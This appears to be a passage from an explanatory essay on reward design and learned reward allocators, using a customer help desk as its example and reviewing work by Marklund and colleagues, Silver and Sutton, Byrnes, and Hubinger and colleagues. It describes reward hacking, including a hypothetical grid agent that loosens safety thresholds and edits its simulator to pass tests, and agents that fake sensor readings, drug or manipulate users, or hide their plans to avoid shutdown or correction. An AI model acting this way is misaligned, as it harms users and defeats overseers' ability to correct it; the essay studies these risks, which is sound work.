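### Are the concepts simpler higher up?

Feedback on whole results is also scarcer. If the Searcher fetches five documents per chat, a thousand chats give human labellers 5,000 documents to judge but only 1,000 answers. The company may be able to compare only a handful of ways to score answers, because testing each one requires retraining the help desk.

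Alignment researchers have debated whether simpler concepts at the higher levels might make up for this. The debate arose from a proposal for a system that learns how to learn what people want. At the lowest level, people judge plans. One level up, they judge collections of plans by whether the system's value estimates are reliable for every plan in the collection. Above that, they judge collections of collections.

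One researcher doubted that people could give good feedback at the upper levels, since advice that fits one case may not fit the next. They also expected the space of concepts to be smaller there, and therefore easier to learn. A second researcher shared both intuitions but wasn't convinced by the one about size, because a naive count gives a larger space at the upper levels. With ten possible answers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of acceptable answers, and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways of sorting those sets into good and bad. A strong preference for simple concepts would reduce these numbers.

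The second researcher suspected that the higher levels only seem simpler because people are worse at telling concepts apart there. People can often predict the results of one action more easily than the results of adopting a whole ethical system. The first researcher accepted this but still held that if good feedback exists at a higher level, the space of concepts there should be smaller. That condition may well not hold, since the lack of good feedback was the original worry.

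This debate has only limited relevance to the help desk, because a finished answer is as concrete as a document and staff can judge both. The doubts apply when the company has to specify something more abstract, such as how an allocator should learn from staff who disagree about what a good answer is.

### How much information does a safe objective need?

Marklund and colleagues measure specification in bits. They call the designers' real preferences over outcomes the true reward, *r*\*. The AI system maximizes a proxy reward, *r̂*, which could come from code, a model trained on people's choices or a written set of principles. The researchers call both rewards consequentialist because each depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. At the help desk, the true reward corresponds to the intended goal and the proxy to the top-level signal.

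The mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, written 𝕀(*r*\*; *r̂*), is how much the proxy reveals on average about the true reward. If eight sets of preferences are equally likely and the proxy narrows them down to two, it carries 2 bits, because it halves the possibilities twice. Designers who convey their wishes in a message of fixed length need at least this many bits, whether the message is a formula or a set of labelled examples.

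Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing an untrained robot with a superintelligent one that maximizes an arbitrary reward. The untrained robot has no information about the world or people's wishes, so it falls over and lies there. The best average result a policy can achieve without that information is the contemporary value, *V*₀. The superintelligent robot is far more dangerous, because it may rearrange the world into something worth nothing to people. The best average result in this case is the primordial value, *V̄*, which they expect to be close to zero. They pick a threshold *V*† between the two values and call anything below it catastrophic.

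Their main theorem concerns a system capable enough to find the policy that maximizes its proxy reward in the real environment. If its average true reward is at or above the threshold, then under the theorem's conditions

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_{o}\, p_{\text{att}}(o)} \;\cdot\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here *p*_att(*o*) is the attainability of an outcome *o*, the chance that a capable system would bring it about if it tried. The other factor measures how far the threshold is from what an arbitrary objective would achieve. Bern(*p*) is a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, *d*_KL is a standard measure of how much two such coins differ, and *σ̄* is the standard deviation of the results with an arbitrary objective.

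A simplified case from the paper helps explain why the factors multiply. Every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Outcomes fall at random into, say, a million groups, one for each situation the system might end up in. Only one group will be attainable, and the designers don't know which. The system will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highest in most groups. Knowing about one group doesn't help with any other, so the designers have to supply the information needed for one group a million times over.

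Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the designers would settle for a system that is safe half the time. For each group they need

$$0.5\,\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.001} + 0.5\,\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.999} \approx 4 \text{ bits}$$

For a million groups, that comes to about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is far less data than developers use to train a language model. The bound becomes impractically large only if safe outcomes are much rarer than assumed here, or if attainable outcomes are much harder to predict.

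Marklund and colleagues think that both are true of advanced systems. Their example is a coding agent, for which an outcome is the entire record of future prompts, data and logs. They give illustrative estimates that specifying one such record might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of such records. But designers would need even a million bits to pick out a safe record only if no more than about one record in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ were safe. Safe records could be that rare because almost every random record is noise, but a person can rule out all of the noise in one sentence.

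The main theorem doesn't allow for such sentences. It assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, which isn't how people's preferences work. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same value, but the values of different cells are still independent. The bound has the same form, but uses the attainability of cells instead of single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the multiplier could still be in the millions or billions, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave other kinds of generalization to future work.

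The bound also requires that what is attainable be independent of what is desirable, and that the designers fix the objective before the system learns about its environment. The paper suggests that continual updating from feedback might avoid the bound. The formula also depends on the most attainable outcome. If the system can nearly always bring about one safe outcome, the multiplier falls to about 1, and a few bits may be enough to specify that outcome. At the help desk, handing the customer over to a member of staff might come close to this, though a help desk that always did so would be useless.

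The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary systems than about extremely capable ones with a huge range of options. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Designers could forbid each trick after learning about it, but they couldn't list them all in advance. The danger here comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that took random actions would hardly manage to get a change accepted.

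Limits on capability change the result. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any budget of bits above zero, some proxy reward within the budget does better than the contemporary value if the system's optimization of it is suitably limited. The proof requires that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true results. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, establishes only that a suitable proxy and limit exist, so designers still have to find them. But it fits the experience that a signal with little information can be useful in a system of modest capability. If the company later replaces its modules with much more capable ones, it may need a more informative signal, even though its customers still want the same things.

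### What an allocator can't add

Marklund and colleagues don't discuss reward allocators, but it is easy to extend their measure to them. Write *S* for the top-level signal and *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ for the module rewards. If everything the allocator has to go on about people's preferences comes from *S*, then

$$r^* \to S \to (g_1,\ldots,g_n) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{I}(r^*;\, g_1,\ldots,g_n) \le \mathbb{I}(r^*;\, S)$$

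This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Processing a message can lose information about its source but can't add any, just as enlarging a photograph doesn't reveal what was outside the frame.

Suppose 1,024 sets of preferences are equally likely, and the top-level signal narrows them down to 64, which provides 4 bits of information. The module rewards can't narrow them any further, however the allocator divides the credit. If some of the 64 favor accuracy and others favor flattery, the Writer's reward may push the Writer toward either one, but that push won't reflect any additional information about what people want.

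An allocator does add information about the system, such as which module's work changed the result. When designers write an objective for the Searcher by hand, they supply this kind of information themselves, based on their beliefs about how documents lead to good answers. An allocator can learn it from experience, as the agents in the Minecraft market did when they learned what to bid.

Premise 4 therefore seems partly right. An allocator doesn't reduce how much information about people's wishes a system needs to reach a given standard, but it can spare people from specifying how the parts fit together. At a help desk with two modules, that may save a few days of thought. In a swarm as large as Kimi K2.5's, people couldn't have supplied that information at all.

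The inequality assumes that the allocator has no other source of information about people. In practice it often has one. If *D* stands for any additional data, such as the text a language model learned from in pretraining, the total is

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\, S, D) = \mathbb{I}(r^*;\, S) + \mathbb{I}(r^*;\, D \mid S)$$

The last term is the information about preferences that the data add to the signal. A log of how long each search took probably adds nothing. Transcripts of staff helping customers may add a lot, and so may internet text in which people complain about companies that misled them. An allocator built on a language model might use these sources to narrow the 64 sets of preferences to 16, a gain of 2 bits that nobody at the company had to write down.

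This looks like the most promising way to get by with less specification. But *Learning Normativity*, an essay on how AI systems could learn correct behavior, cautions that a system can't learn norms just by learning human behavior, even though that behavior contains a lot of information about norms. For example, the transcripts may show staff hurrying customers off the line shortly before closing time, and a model that copies the staff will copy that too.

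### Value biases from pretraining

Pretraining can also add leanings that nobody asked for. The best evidence comes from reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers usually build one by taking an existing language model, called the base model, and training it further on people's choices. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the base model still affects the reward model's preferences after that training.

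They examined ten leading open-weight reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They gave each model 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing, and recorded its score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They then used a word list from psychology to compare the ranks of words about agency, or individual goals ("success", "freedom"), with those of words about communion, or relationships ("love", "friends").

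When asked about the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were asked about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, with Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation) of 0.40 to 0.43. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

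Different training data can't explain all of this. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The one based on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", and the one based on Llama to variations of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to such words, even before any instruction tuning. They also compared Llama and Gemma models of different sizes in 21 pairings. In every pairing, Llama leaned more towards "Freedom" relative to "Love" than Gemma did, and the gap generally grew with model size.

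To test whether more feedback would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. On about 77,000 human preferences, the gap narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. With a second dataset, in amounts from 13,000 to 106,000 preferences, it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both after 100,000. Two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences also had a large gap, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

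These tests mostly used one-word answers and covered only a few kinds of value, so they don't show how much a base model would affect the grading of a full reply to a customer. Preferring love to freedom isn't a mistake, but the developers of these reward models were trying to capture what people prefer, and part of the result depended on which company's language model they started from.

The same could happen at the help desk if a language model grades the answers or divides the credit. A Gemma-based judge might favor sympathetic replies, while a Llama-based one might favor replies that help customers solve the problem themselves. The company could try to correct this with preferences from its own staff, but if they compared 200 pairs of answers a week, they would need nearly ten years to make 100,000 comparisons.

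## Can users' feedback serve as the top-level signal?

The help desk's staff can compare only a few hundred answers a week, but every customer reacts to the answer she gets. If those reactions could train the allocator, the company might not have to define what a good answer is. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) propose something close to this for a single AI agent. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions instead of from human text and judgements.

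They object that current methods usually have human experts grade an action before anyone knows its consequences. An expert may approve a cake recipe that turns out badly. A grounded reward, in their terms, comes from the consequences themselves, such as whether the person who ate the cake found it tasty. Many other signals are grounded in this way, including sales, exam results, error rates and energy use. But an agent that maximizes only one of them won't do whatever its user wants, so something has to choose and combine signals for each request.

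### A reward for getting fitter

Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number, the agent's reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on her heart rate, how long she sleeps and how many steps she takes. If she asks for help with Spanish, it might depend on her exam results. She can also report how satisfied she is, and further training then adjusts the network to raise her satisfaction. They describe this as bilevel optimisation, with the user's feedback as the top-level goal and grounded signals, such as heart rate and exam results, below it.

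In the simplest version, the network would only choose weights:

$$r = w_1 h + w_2 s + w_3 p$$

Here *h*, *s* and *p* are the improvements in heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose the network starts with most of the weight on steps. The agent learns that hourly reminders get the user to walk more, but after a week her knees hurt and she says she is unhappy. Training lowers *w*₃ and raises *w*₂, and the agent starts suggesting that she go to bed earlier.

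The user supplied a request and a complaint. The network turned the request into a measure and changed that measure after the complaint. The agent learned which suggestions affect this user. Developers supplied the rest: the tracker and its measurements, the question about satisfaction, the range of rewards the network can express, and a rule for how far one complaint should shift the weights.

This could greatly reduce how much people have to specify. A tracker that takes a reading every minute produces 10,080 readings a week, while the user might answer one question. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human data will support a lot of autonomous learning, so they are in effect claiming that the need for specification can be reduced. They offer the idea as a sketch, without experiments, and add that other approaches may also work.

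### From one agent to several modules

The fitness network has many signals and one learner, while an allocator usually has one score and several learners. The company could combine the two designs in a network that takes in clicks, ratings, chat length, repeat contacts and refunds, and gives separate rewards to the Searcher and the Writer. Customer satisfaction would still be the top-level signal.

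Credit assignment makes the combined version harder to train. The user with sore knees has only one coach to complain about, but a customer who gets a wrong answer can't tell whether the Searcher or the Writer caused it, and probably doesn't know there are two modules. With five signals and two modules, a network that only chooses weights has to learn ten weights instead of five from the same number of complaints. The fitness user can also judge months of coaching, whereas a customer may contact the help desk only once.

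### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that the most powerful future AI may be agents that learn from experience. But he thinks this plan for their rewards would fail, and that the failure would be catastrophic if the agent were capable enough.

He first considers rewards based on measurements. If the reward depends on the steps a tracker records, the agent can gain by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. It can increase sleep by drugging the user, or improve all three measures by forcing her to exercise. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results can bribe or threaten the examiner.

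Byrnes points out that the user's feedback is one more measurement. An agent could get good feedback by pressuring or manipulating the user, or by exploiting the way the software records satisfaction. So even though nobody would be satisfied with being drugged, the feedback might not prevent an agent from drugging the user. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one could also view the feedback as the agent's single overall objective, and Byrnes has the same answer to that version.

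He isn't entirely sure he has understood the proposal, but he reads it as a small learner inside the reward function. Two buttons marked "good" and "bad" train this learner, which sets the weights on perhaps 100 measurements. His next objection is that choosing well among the possible weights doesn't help if all of them lead to dangerous behavior, and he calls such a family of reward functions "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

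A small example with invented numbers shows how a whole family can fail. Suppose the fitness agent can either coach the user honestly or feed false readings into the tracker's software:

| Plan | Heart rate | Sleep | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| False readings | 9 | 9 | 9 |

For any weights, the false readings earn more than the coaching by

$$5w_1 + 6w_2 + 4w_3$$

This is positive unless every weight is zero or some are negative, and a negative weight would penalize the user for actually sleeping or walking more. So no sensible weights favor coaching. A more flexible network could learn to discount perfect scores, but then the agent could fake the readings of someone who is gradually getting fitter. If the faked data are identical to real data, any reward function that depends only on those data must reward both plans equally.

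Byrnes also considers adding a more sophisticated learning algorithm to the reward function. That algorithm needs training data and an objective of its own, and he expects an agent to find ways to exploit those too. He thinks the addition may change the form of specification gaming but won't end it.

These arguments depend heavily on what the agent can do. Byrnes gives examples of how each kind of reward could go wrong, but doesn't prove that every reward function in every family is dangerous. A fitness app that can only send text messages can't drug anyone, and the user will notice if it claims she walked ten miles on a day she spent in bed. For that app, the family may contain good reward functions. The same functions could become bad if a later version can control her devices and spend her money.

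### Does the correction arrive before the harm?

In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver responds to the thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them. He says that a system with human well-being as its overall goal would respond to people's distress and switch to a different combination of signals once it started to make too many paperclips. He adds that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe will take an enormous amount of research. Silver and Sutton make the same argument in their essay, comparing the system's change of signals to the way people revise the goals they set for one another when they notice someone gaming the system. They say that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

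Marklund and colleagues' theorem about how much information a safe objective needs applies to objectives that designers fix in advance, so continuing feedback avoids this one obstacle. With feedback, nobody has to foresee every bad outcome, but someone has to notice each one while there is still time to act.

Whether users' feedback can serve as the top-level signal at the help desk depends on the mistake. If the Writer becomes rude, customers will complain the same day. The wrong answer about warranties for café kettles draws no complaints until a kettle breaks. If 50 customers a week received that answer and the first kettle broke after two years, the help desk would have given 5,200 wrong answers before receiving any negative feedback about them. During those two years, the customers' satisfaction would train the modules to give more wrong answers.

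The company could survive this and pay compensation. But a late correction can't undo irreversible harm, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene. They also suggest that the physical world will slow agents down, since a drug trial can't finish overnight. That would give people more time, but a slow process can also delay the evidence that something is wrong, as it does with the kettles.

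A capable agent could also deliberately delay the correction. If it is pursuing the current combination of signals and can predict that a complaint will change that combination, the complaint is an obstacle to its plan. An agent that plans well would prepare for the possibility that its programmers will switch it off or edit it, which Byrnes compares to packing a lunch because the cafeteria might be closed. It might hide what it is doing until the programmers can no longer stop it.

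The overall goal of Silver's paperclip system is instead people's well-being, so it would have no reason to resist a change that served this goal better. But the developers have to measure well-being, and if they use signals of distress and happiness, the agent has a reason to influence the people who produce them.

### Can the agent influence the person who corrects it?

Even a modest system can influence its feedback. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 70 would rate their answer 9 and 30 would rate it 3, for an average of 7.2. If the Writer learns to invite ratings only when a chat has gone well, the average rises to 9 even though the answers are no better. The company can prevent this by sending the invitations itself, but then it is specifying a limit on what the Writer may do, and it can do that only after realizing that invitations are a problem.

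Punishing dishonesty has a similar weakness. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because it applies only when someone detects the lie. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), his essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), makes the same point about happiness. A designer may think a reward means that it is good if a person is happy, but a powerful optimizer would maximize the probability that she is happy, which it could do by drugging her.

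One reader of the 2025 essay thought ordinary human feedback would prevent problems like forced exercise. They reasoned that an agent early in training is too weak to force people to do anything, so its attempts would earn bad feedback and it would learn not to try. Byrnes replied that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, would learn early on that losing its queen is bad, but could still discover later that giving up the queen wins in some positions.

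The comparison is fair for an agent that keeps learning and looks for new strategies, but AlphaZero could safely try out sacrifices in millions of practice games. An agent that threatened its user would probably get only a few attempts before someone switched it off. It would have to predict that a threat would succeed without having practised, so the danger depends on how well it can plan.

In the same discussion, Byrnes accepts that feedback could work well for quite a long time. He imagines an owner who tells an AI system to earn a billion dollars and can reward it by pressing a button. She presses the button only after the money has been in her account for a while and she has checked where it came from. If she regrets pressing it, she can undo the training that followed. Another reader objects that keeping people involved would destroy most of the value of automation. Byrnes answers that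 the owner judges only the finished result, much as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

He compares the system's position to that of an addict with only one supplier. The system will do what the owner asks as long as it can't take control of the button. He also thinks the method fails for work people can't judge even in hindsight. His example is research on AI alignment, where experts have disagreed for years, so some of them must have found bad arguments convincing.

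The help desk could use a version of the delayed button by asking customers for a rating a month after the chat instead of at the end. By then, a customer who tried to return her kettle would know whether the answer was right, and the Writer's pleasant tone would affect her rating less. But fewer people would reply, so the modules would have to learn from fewer and later rewards. A month would also be too short for customers to find out whether the answers to their warranty questions were right.

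### Train, inspect and fix

Developers already correct rewards by hand. They train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward or the training environment if they don't like the result, and train it again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and thinks it works well today. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game collected points by going in circles while on fire. A developer could fix that by rewarding the boat for passing markers along the course.

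Byrnes expects the feedback loop to fail once agents can plan around it. One reader suggested Silver might reply that people will see weaker agents misbehave first and solve the problem before it becomes dangerous. Another argued that companies would have to solve specification gaming to make their agents more capable, because an agent that writes convincing but worthless research papers isn't much use to anyone. Byrnes thinks that companies will fix whatever problems users can see, since that is enough to make money, and that these fixes will also remove the warning signs.

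He returned to the question in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), which concerns artificial general intelligence that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or planning. He argues that even if people see bad behavior in time, they may only know how to block that particular behavior. His example is a program that evolved to play tic-tac-toe on an endless board and won by requesting moves so far away that its opponent's software crashed. The programmer could rule out that trick, but the program would still be trying to win by any available means. This is harmless in a game, where the programmer can add a rule after each new trick, but an agent acting in the real world may not leave anyone the chance to do so.

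Byrnes also objects that the inputs that maximize a learned model's output are often bizarre, which applies to a reward network because it is a learned model. He expects that a clever person who was paid to get the highest possible score from a language model judge, and had years to practise, would end up with a trick for fooling it. Developers could penalize plans that look unlike anything in the training data, but this would also discourage the original ideas they want from the agent. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, users' complaints would keep correcting the network. That helps only with tricks that users notice, and each correction gives the agent a slightly different network to exploit.

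In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) found problems with trial and error on a much smaller scale. Their computational experiments confirmed that a reward function can be overfit to one learning algorithm and its settings, and so may work less well with others. They then observed experts designing rewards and found the same kind of overfitting. The experts also tended to score each action in each situation separately, although a learning algorithm maximizes the total score. Some of the resulting rewards specified the wrong task. If the company tunes its rewards until the current Searcher and Writer behave well, it may have to start again when it replaces them.

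Nobody has shown when the loop will stop working. Another reader of the 2025 essay expects fixes to hold in every case that developers test, up to some level of capability, and thinks the important question is what that level is. If the fixes fail early, companies will have to invest in better methods. If they fail late, AI systems may already be able to help find those methods. The danger is that they fail in between, when AI can speed up AI research but can't yet do reliable alignment research.

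Byrnes exempts today's language models from most of his argument because he thinks their behavior comes mainly from imitating people. One reader of his essay on superintelligence replied that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of these models' training, and suggested that optimists would expect models built on human imitation to keep human-like goals. The help desk's modules are language models that continue to learn from rewards, so his warning applies to them only in part, but it applies more strongly the longer they learn this way.

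Sutton has questioned the fear of AI more generally. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asks whether the threat is a property of future AI systems or something people project onto them. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports his claim, made in Shanghai in September 2025, that certain organizations and people stoke this fear and benefit from it. Even if he is right about them, that doesn't show how a reward network would deal with an agent that manipulates its user.

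Silver and Sutton have both gone on to build such agents, and Byrnes lists Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton's Oak Lab among the efforts that worry him. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Oak Lab's founders, presents their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating. If so, a learned reward needs constant updating too, and people have to keep supplying feedback for as long as the agent runs, whereas a fixed objective would require most of that work at the start.

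### A good member of the family

Byrnes sees some role for trial and error. In a later exchange about searching for reward functions in simulated worlds, he agreed that even an ideal reward function may have settings that are very hard to predict without trial and error. For example, people's innate drives vary in strength, and an extreme in either direction tends to cause serious problems. He wouldn't know how to find the right strengths except from data. But he requires that the reward functions being searched include some good ones. He also warned that a good result in testing may not carry over to the real world, since an AI system might learn to be compassionate towards other AI systems but indifferent to humans.

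In his 2026 essay, he doubts that anyone can yet meet this condition. Developers can feasibly search over a few settings, but he thinks every agent in any family they could write down today would be ruthless. Evolution found reward functions that make people care about one another, but it searched over entire learning systems. He cites an estimate that this search took about as much computation as training GPT-5 a quadrillion times.

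Human social instincts are therefore his main reason for hope. *Reward Function Design* (2025), his introduction to the problem, treats them as apparent proof that suitable reward functions exist. Readers have proposed their own candidates. One would change an agent's goals so that it has no incentive to fool the people or programs monitoring it, though someone replied that this was more about the agent's motivations than its reward function. Another is Payment-Augmented RL, which its proposer argues developers could use in their next training run.

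For a system as limited as the help desk, the company can probably add a good member itself. Suppose staff check a sample of answers and score their accuracy, and the Writer's reward becomes the customer rating plus *w* times this audit score. In the earlier example with a thorough search, an accurate answer had a rating of 8 and a true value of 10, and a flattering one had 9 and 4. If the audit measures the true value correctly, the Writer earns more for accuracy when

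$$8 + 10w > 9 + 4w, \quad \text{that is, when } w > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

The family now contains good reward functions, but customers' feedback won't select them. Unless the company sets the weight itself or includes the audit in the top-level signal, further training on ratings would undo the improvement, as with the allocator that rewarded accuracy by mistake.

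## Could the allocator acquire an objective of its own?

Even if the company added the audit score to the top-level signal, and the combined signal ranked every answer exactly as the company would, the allocator could still go wrong. Training keeps whatever way of dividing credit got good scores on the training chats, and several ways may have done about equally well there. The differences between them may matter only later, when the chats or the modules change.

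*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the standard account of how a trained model could end up with an objective of its own. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a model's parameters. A bottle cap is not, because although a designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle, the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Most trained models are probably more like the bottle cap, but training could also produce a model that runs its own search, which the paper calls mesa-optimization, from a Greek word for "below". The base objective is the signal that people chose for training, and the mesa-objective is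 the standard that the model's own search uses.

Nobody writes the mesa-objective, and training usually selects models only by their results. For example, an agent might learn to navigate mazes in which every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects.

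### Four places where aims can part

Between what the company wants and what a module ends up doing, the aim can change at four points.

| From | To | Possible mismatch at the help desk | Also with hand-written module objectives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Top-level signal | Customers rate flattering answers above accurate ones | Yes, between the goal and each written objective |
| Top-level signal | Allocator | The allocator learns to credit whichever module acted last | No |
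| Allocator | Module reward | The allocator's scores also favor a style of writing that has nothing to do with credit | No |
| Module reward | What the module learns | The Writer earns rewards for citing the returns policy and starts citing it in answers about warranties | Yes |

Hubinger and colleagues use "outer alignment" for the problem of matching the training signal to the intended goal, and "inner alignment" for the problem of matching a mesa-objective to the training signal. An allocator adds two gaps that hand-written objectives don't have. The company may still get closer to its intended goal if a single top-level signal is so much easier to get right that the gap between that signal and the goal shrinks by more than the two new gaps add.

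The gap between the allocator and the module rewards may matter even though a reward is only a number. When an AI judge supplies the rewards, the learner is optimizing one model's approximation of what people value, as Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested how much can pass through the scores alone. They used a prompt or extra training to make a judge prefer one animal, such as elephants. The judge then scored lists of invented syllables or numbers written by a small language model, the student, which never saw the animal's name. The researchers compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal.

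In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the results established that the student's preference had moved toward its judge's animal. Removing only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed eliminated the effect. The effect was small, though. One shift, reported for scale, changes the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and in several versions the student's actual answers hardly changed. There was no detectable transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

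How much of a judge's bias is passed on may also depend on the form of its verdict. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge that was only prompted to have a bias passed on nothing detectable when it had to write down which of two answers it preferred. A judge trained to have the bias did pass something on, though less than with direct scoring. Researchers planted the preference in all of these experiments, so the results concern how a preference is passed on rather than how an allocator would acquire one. The value biases that reward models inherit from pretraining could presumably be passed on in the same way.

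### The module that acted last

Suppose the help desk's allocator gives the whole score for each chat to the module it identifies as decisive. In 95 of 100 training chats, the Writer was decisive and also acted last. In the other five, the Searcher was decisive. After training, the company adds a third module, the Checker, which reads each answer before it goes out. The Checker corrects something important in only two of every 100 chats.

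| Rule the allocator might learn | Correct credit in training | Correct credit with the Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the module that made the difference | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Credit the Writer | 95 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Credit whichever module acted last | 95 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

"Credit the Writer" and "credit whichever module acted last" give identical results in every training chat, so the training data can't determine which rule the allocator learns. That depends on something else, such as which rule is simpler for that kind of network to represent.

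If the allocator learned to credit the last module, the Checker now gets all the credit, even for good answers it passes on unchanged. The Writer gets nothing whether its answers are good or bad, so nothing trains it to improve. If the modules can choose when to act, the Searcher may learn to get the credit by sending a pointless message at the end of each chat. This is an allocation error, so the company could notice it when ratings stop rising, but it would have to think to look at the allocator.

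### An error or an objective?

A network could apply "credit whichever module acted last" as a fixed rule without having it as an aim. It would turn a transcript into a module's name without considering any alternatives. Describing such an allocator as trying to please the last module would be like describing a bottle cap as trying to hold water. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective, which the system's internal search uses, from the behavioral objective, which an observer could infer from what the system does.

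An internal search is hard to detect with current tools. A more practical test is to block one way of reaching a result and see whether the system finds another. For example, an allocator might have scored best in training when the modules behaved predictably. If the company then capped the allocator's reward to the Writer for standard replies, a fixed rule would carry on under the cap, but an allocator that pursued predictability might start rewarding the Searcher for fetching the same few documents every time.

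Whether training produces a search depends partly on the task. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each requiring completely different behavior. Training has a total amount of optimization power *P*, measured in bits. It can spend this power on preparing the model for each situation in advance, or on giving the model a search that applies *x* bits of its own in whatever situation comes up. Building that search costs *f*(*x*). The best amount of search is

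$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search uses 100 of it. Using all of *P* for search provides 10 bits in each situation, however many kinds of situation there are. Preparation alone provides 100 bits for each of ten kinds but only one bit for each of 1,000, so diverse tasks favor models that search.

A model also needs enough capacity to run a search, and memory helps because it allows longer computations. Pressure to keep a model's program short favors search, since "find a way through the maze" is shorter than a list of turns. Pressure to answer quickly discourages search. Tasks that require predicting people may also encourage it, because people plan, and a model that can represent planning may reuse that ability.

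LEAD-RL's judge, which labels each subagent's report as helpful, neutral or harmful, is at one end of this range. The language model behind it may well be large enough to plan, but it handles one report at a time, and no later reward depends on the label it chooses.

The other extreme would be an allocator trained as an agent. Suppose it sets the module rewards every day for a year, remembers what it has tried, and receives one score for the help desk's results at the end. It could then raise its score by planning, for example by holding back the Writer's rewards until the Searcher is reliable, or by accepting a bad month to get better modules later. To do this well, it would need to predict how modules learn and how customers react. The recurrent reward networks of Zheng and colleagues already had memory and a training signal that covered an agent's whole lifetime, but they were small networks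 in grid worlds.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a learned search is less useful when programmers have already built a strong search into the system and the learned model only supplies the objective. An allocator is in a similar position, because the modules' training does most of the searching and the allocator supplies the rewards. This reduces the pressure on the allocator to learn a search of its own.

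But this also means that a mistake in the allocator can have the same effect as an objective. If the allocator generalizes incorrectly and credits whichever module acted last, the modules will learn to find ways to act last. The company then has a problem whether or not the allocator has an aim of its own.

### Evolution and human drives

Human evolution is the standard example of a selection process that produced systems whose aims differ from the selection criterion. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on their genes, but people care about food, friends and comfort, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues explain this partly by how hard the real criterion is to pursue. Because stubbing a toe hurts, a child can learn to avoid it without working out that it slightly lowers the chances of reproducing twenty years later. An allocator could take a shortcut for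 the same reason, since finding out who acted last is much easier than finding out who made the difference.

In *The Technical Alignment Problem* (2026), Byrnes warns that people use this example in two ways. In one version, evolution is the training process and the brain is the trained model. In the other, the genome is like code written by programmers, including innate drives that serve as a reward function. Training then takes place during a person's life.

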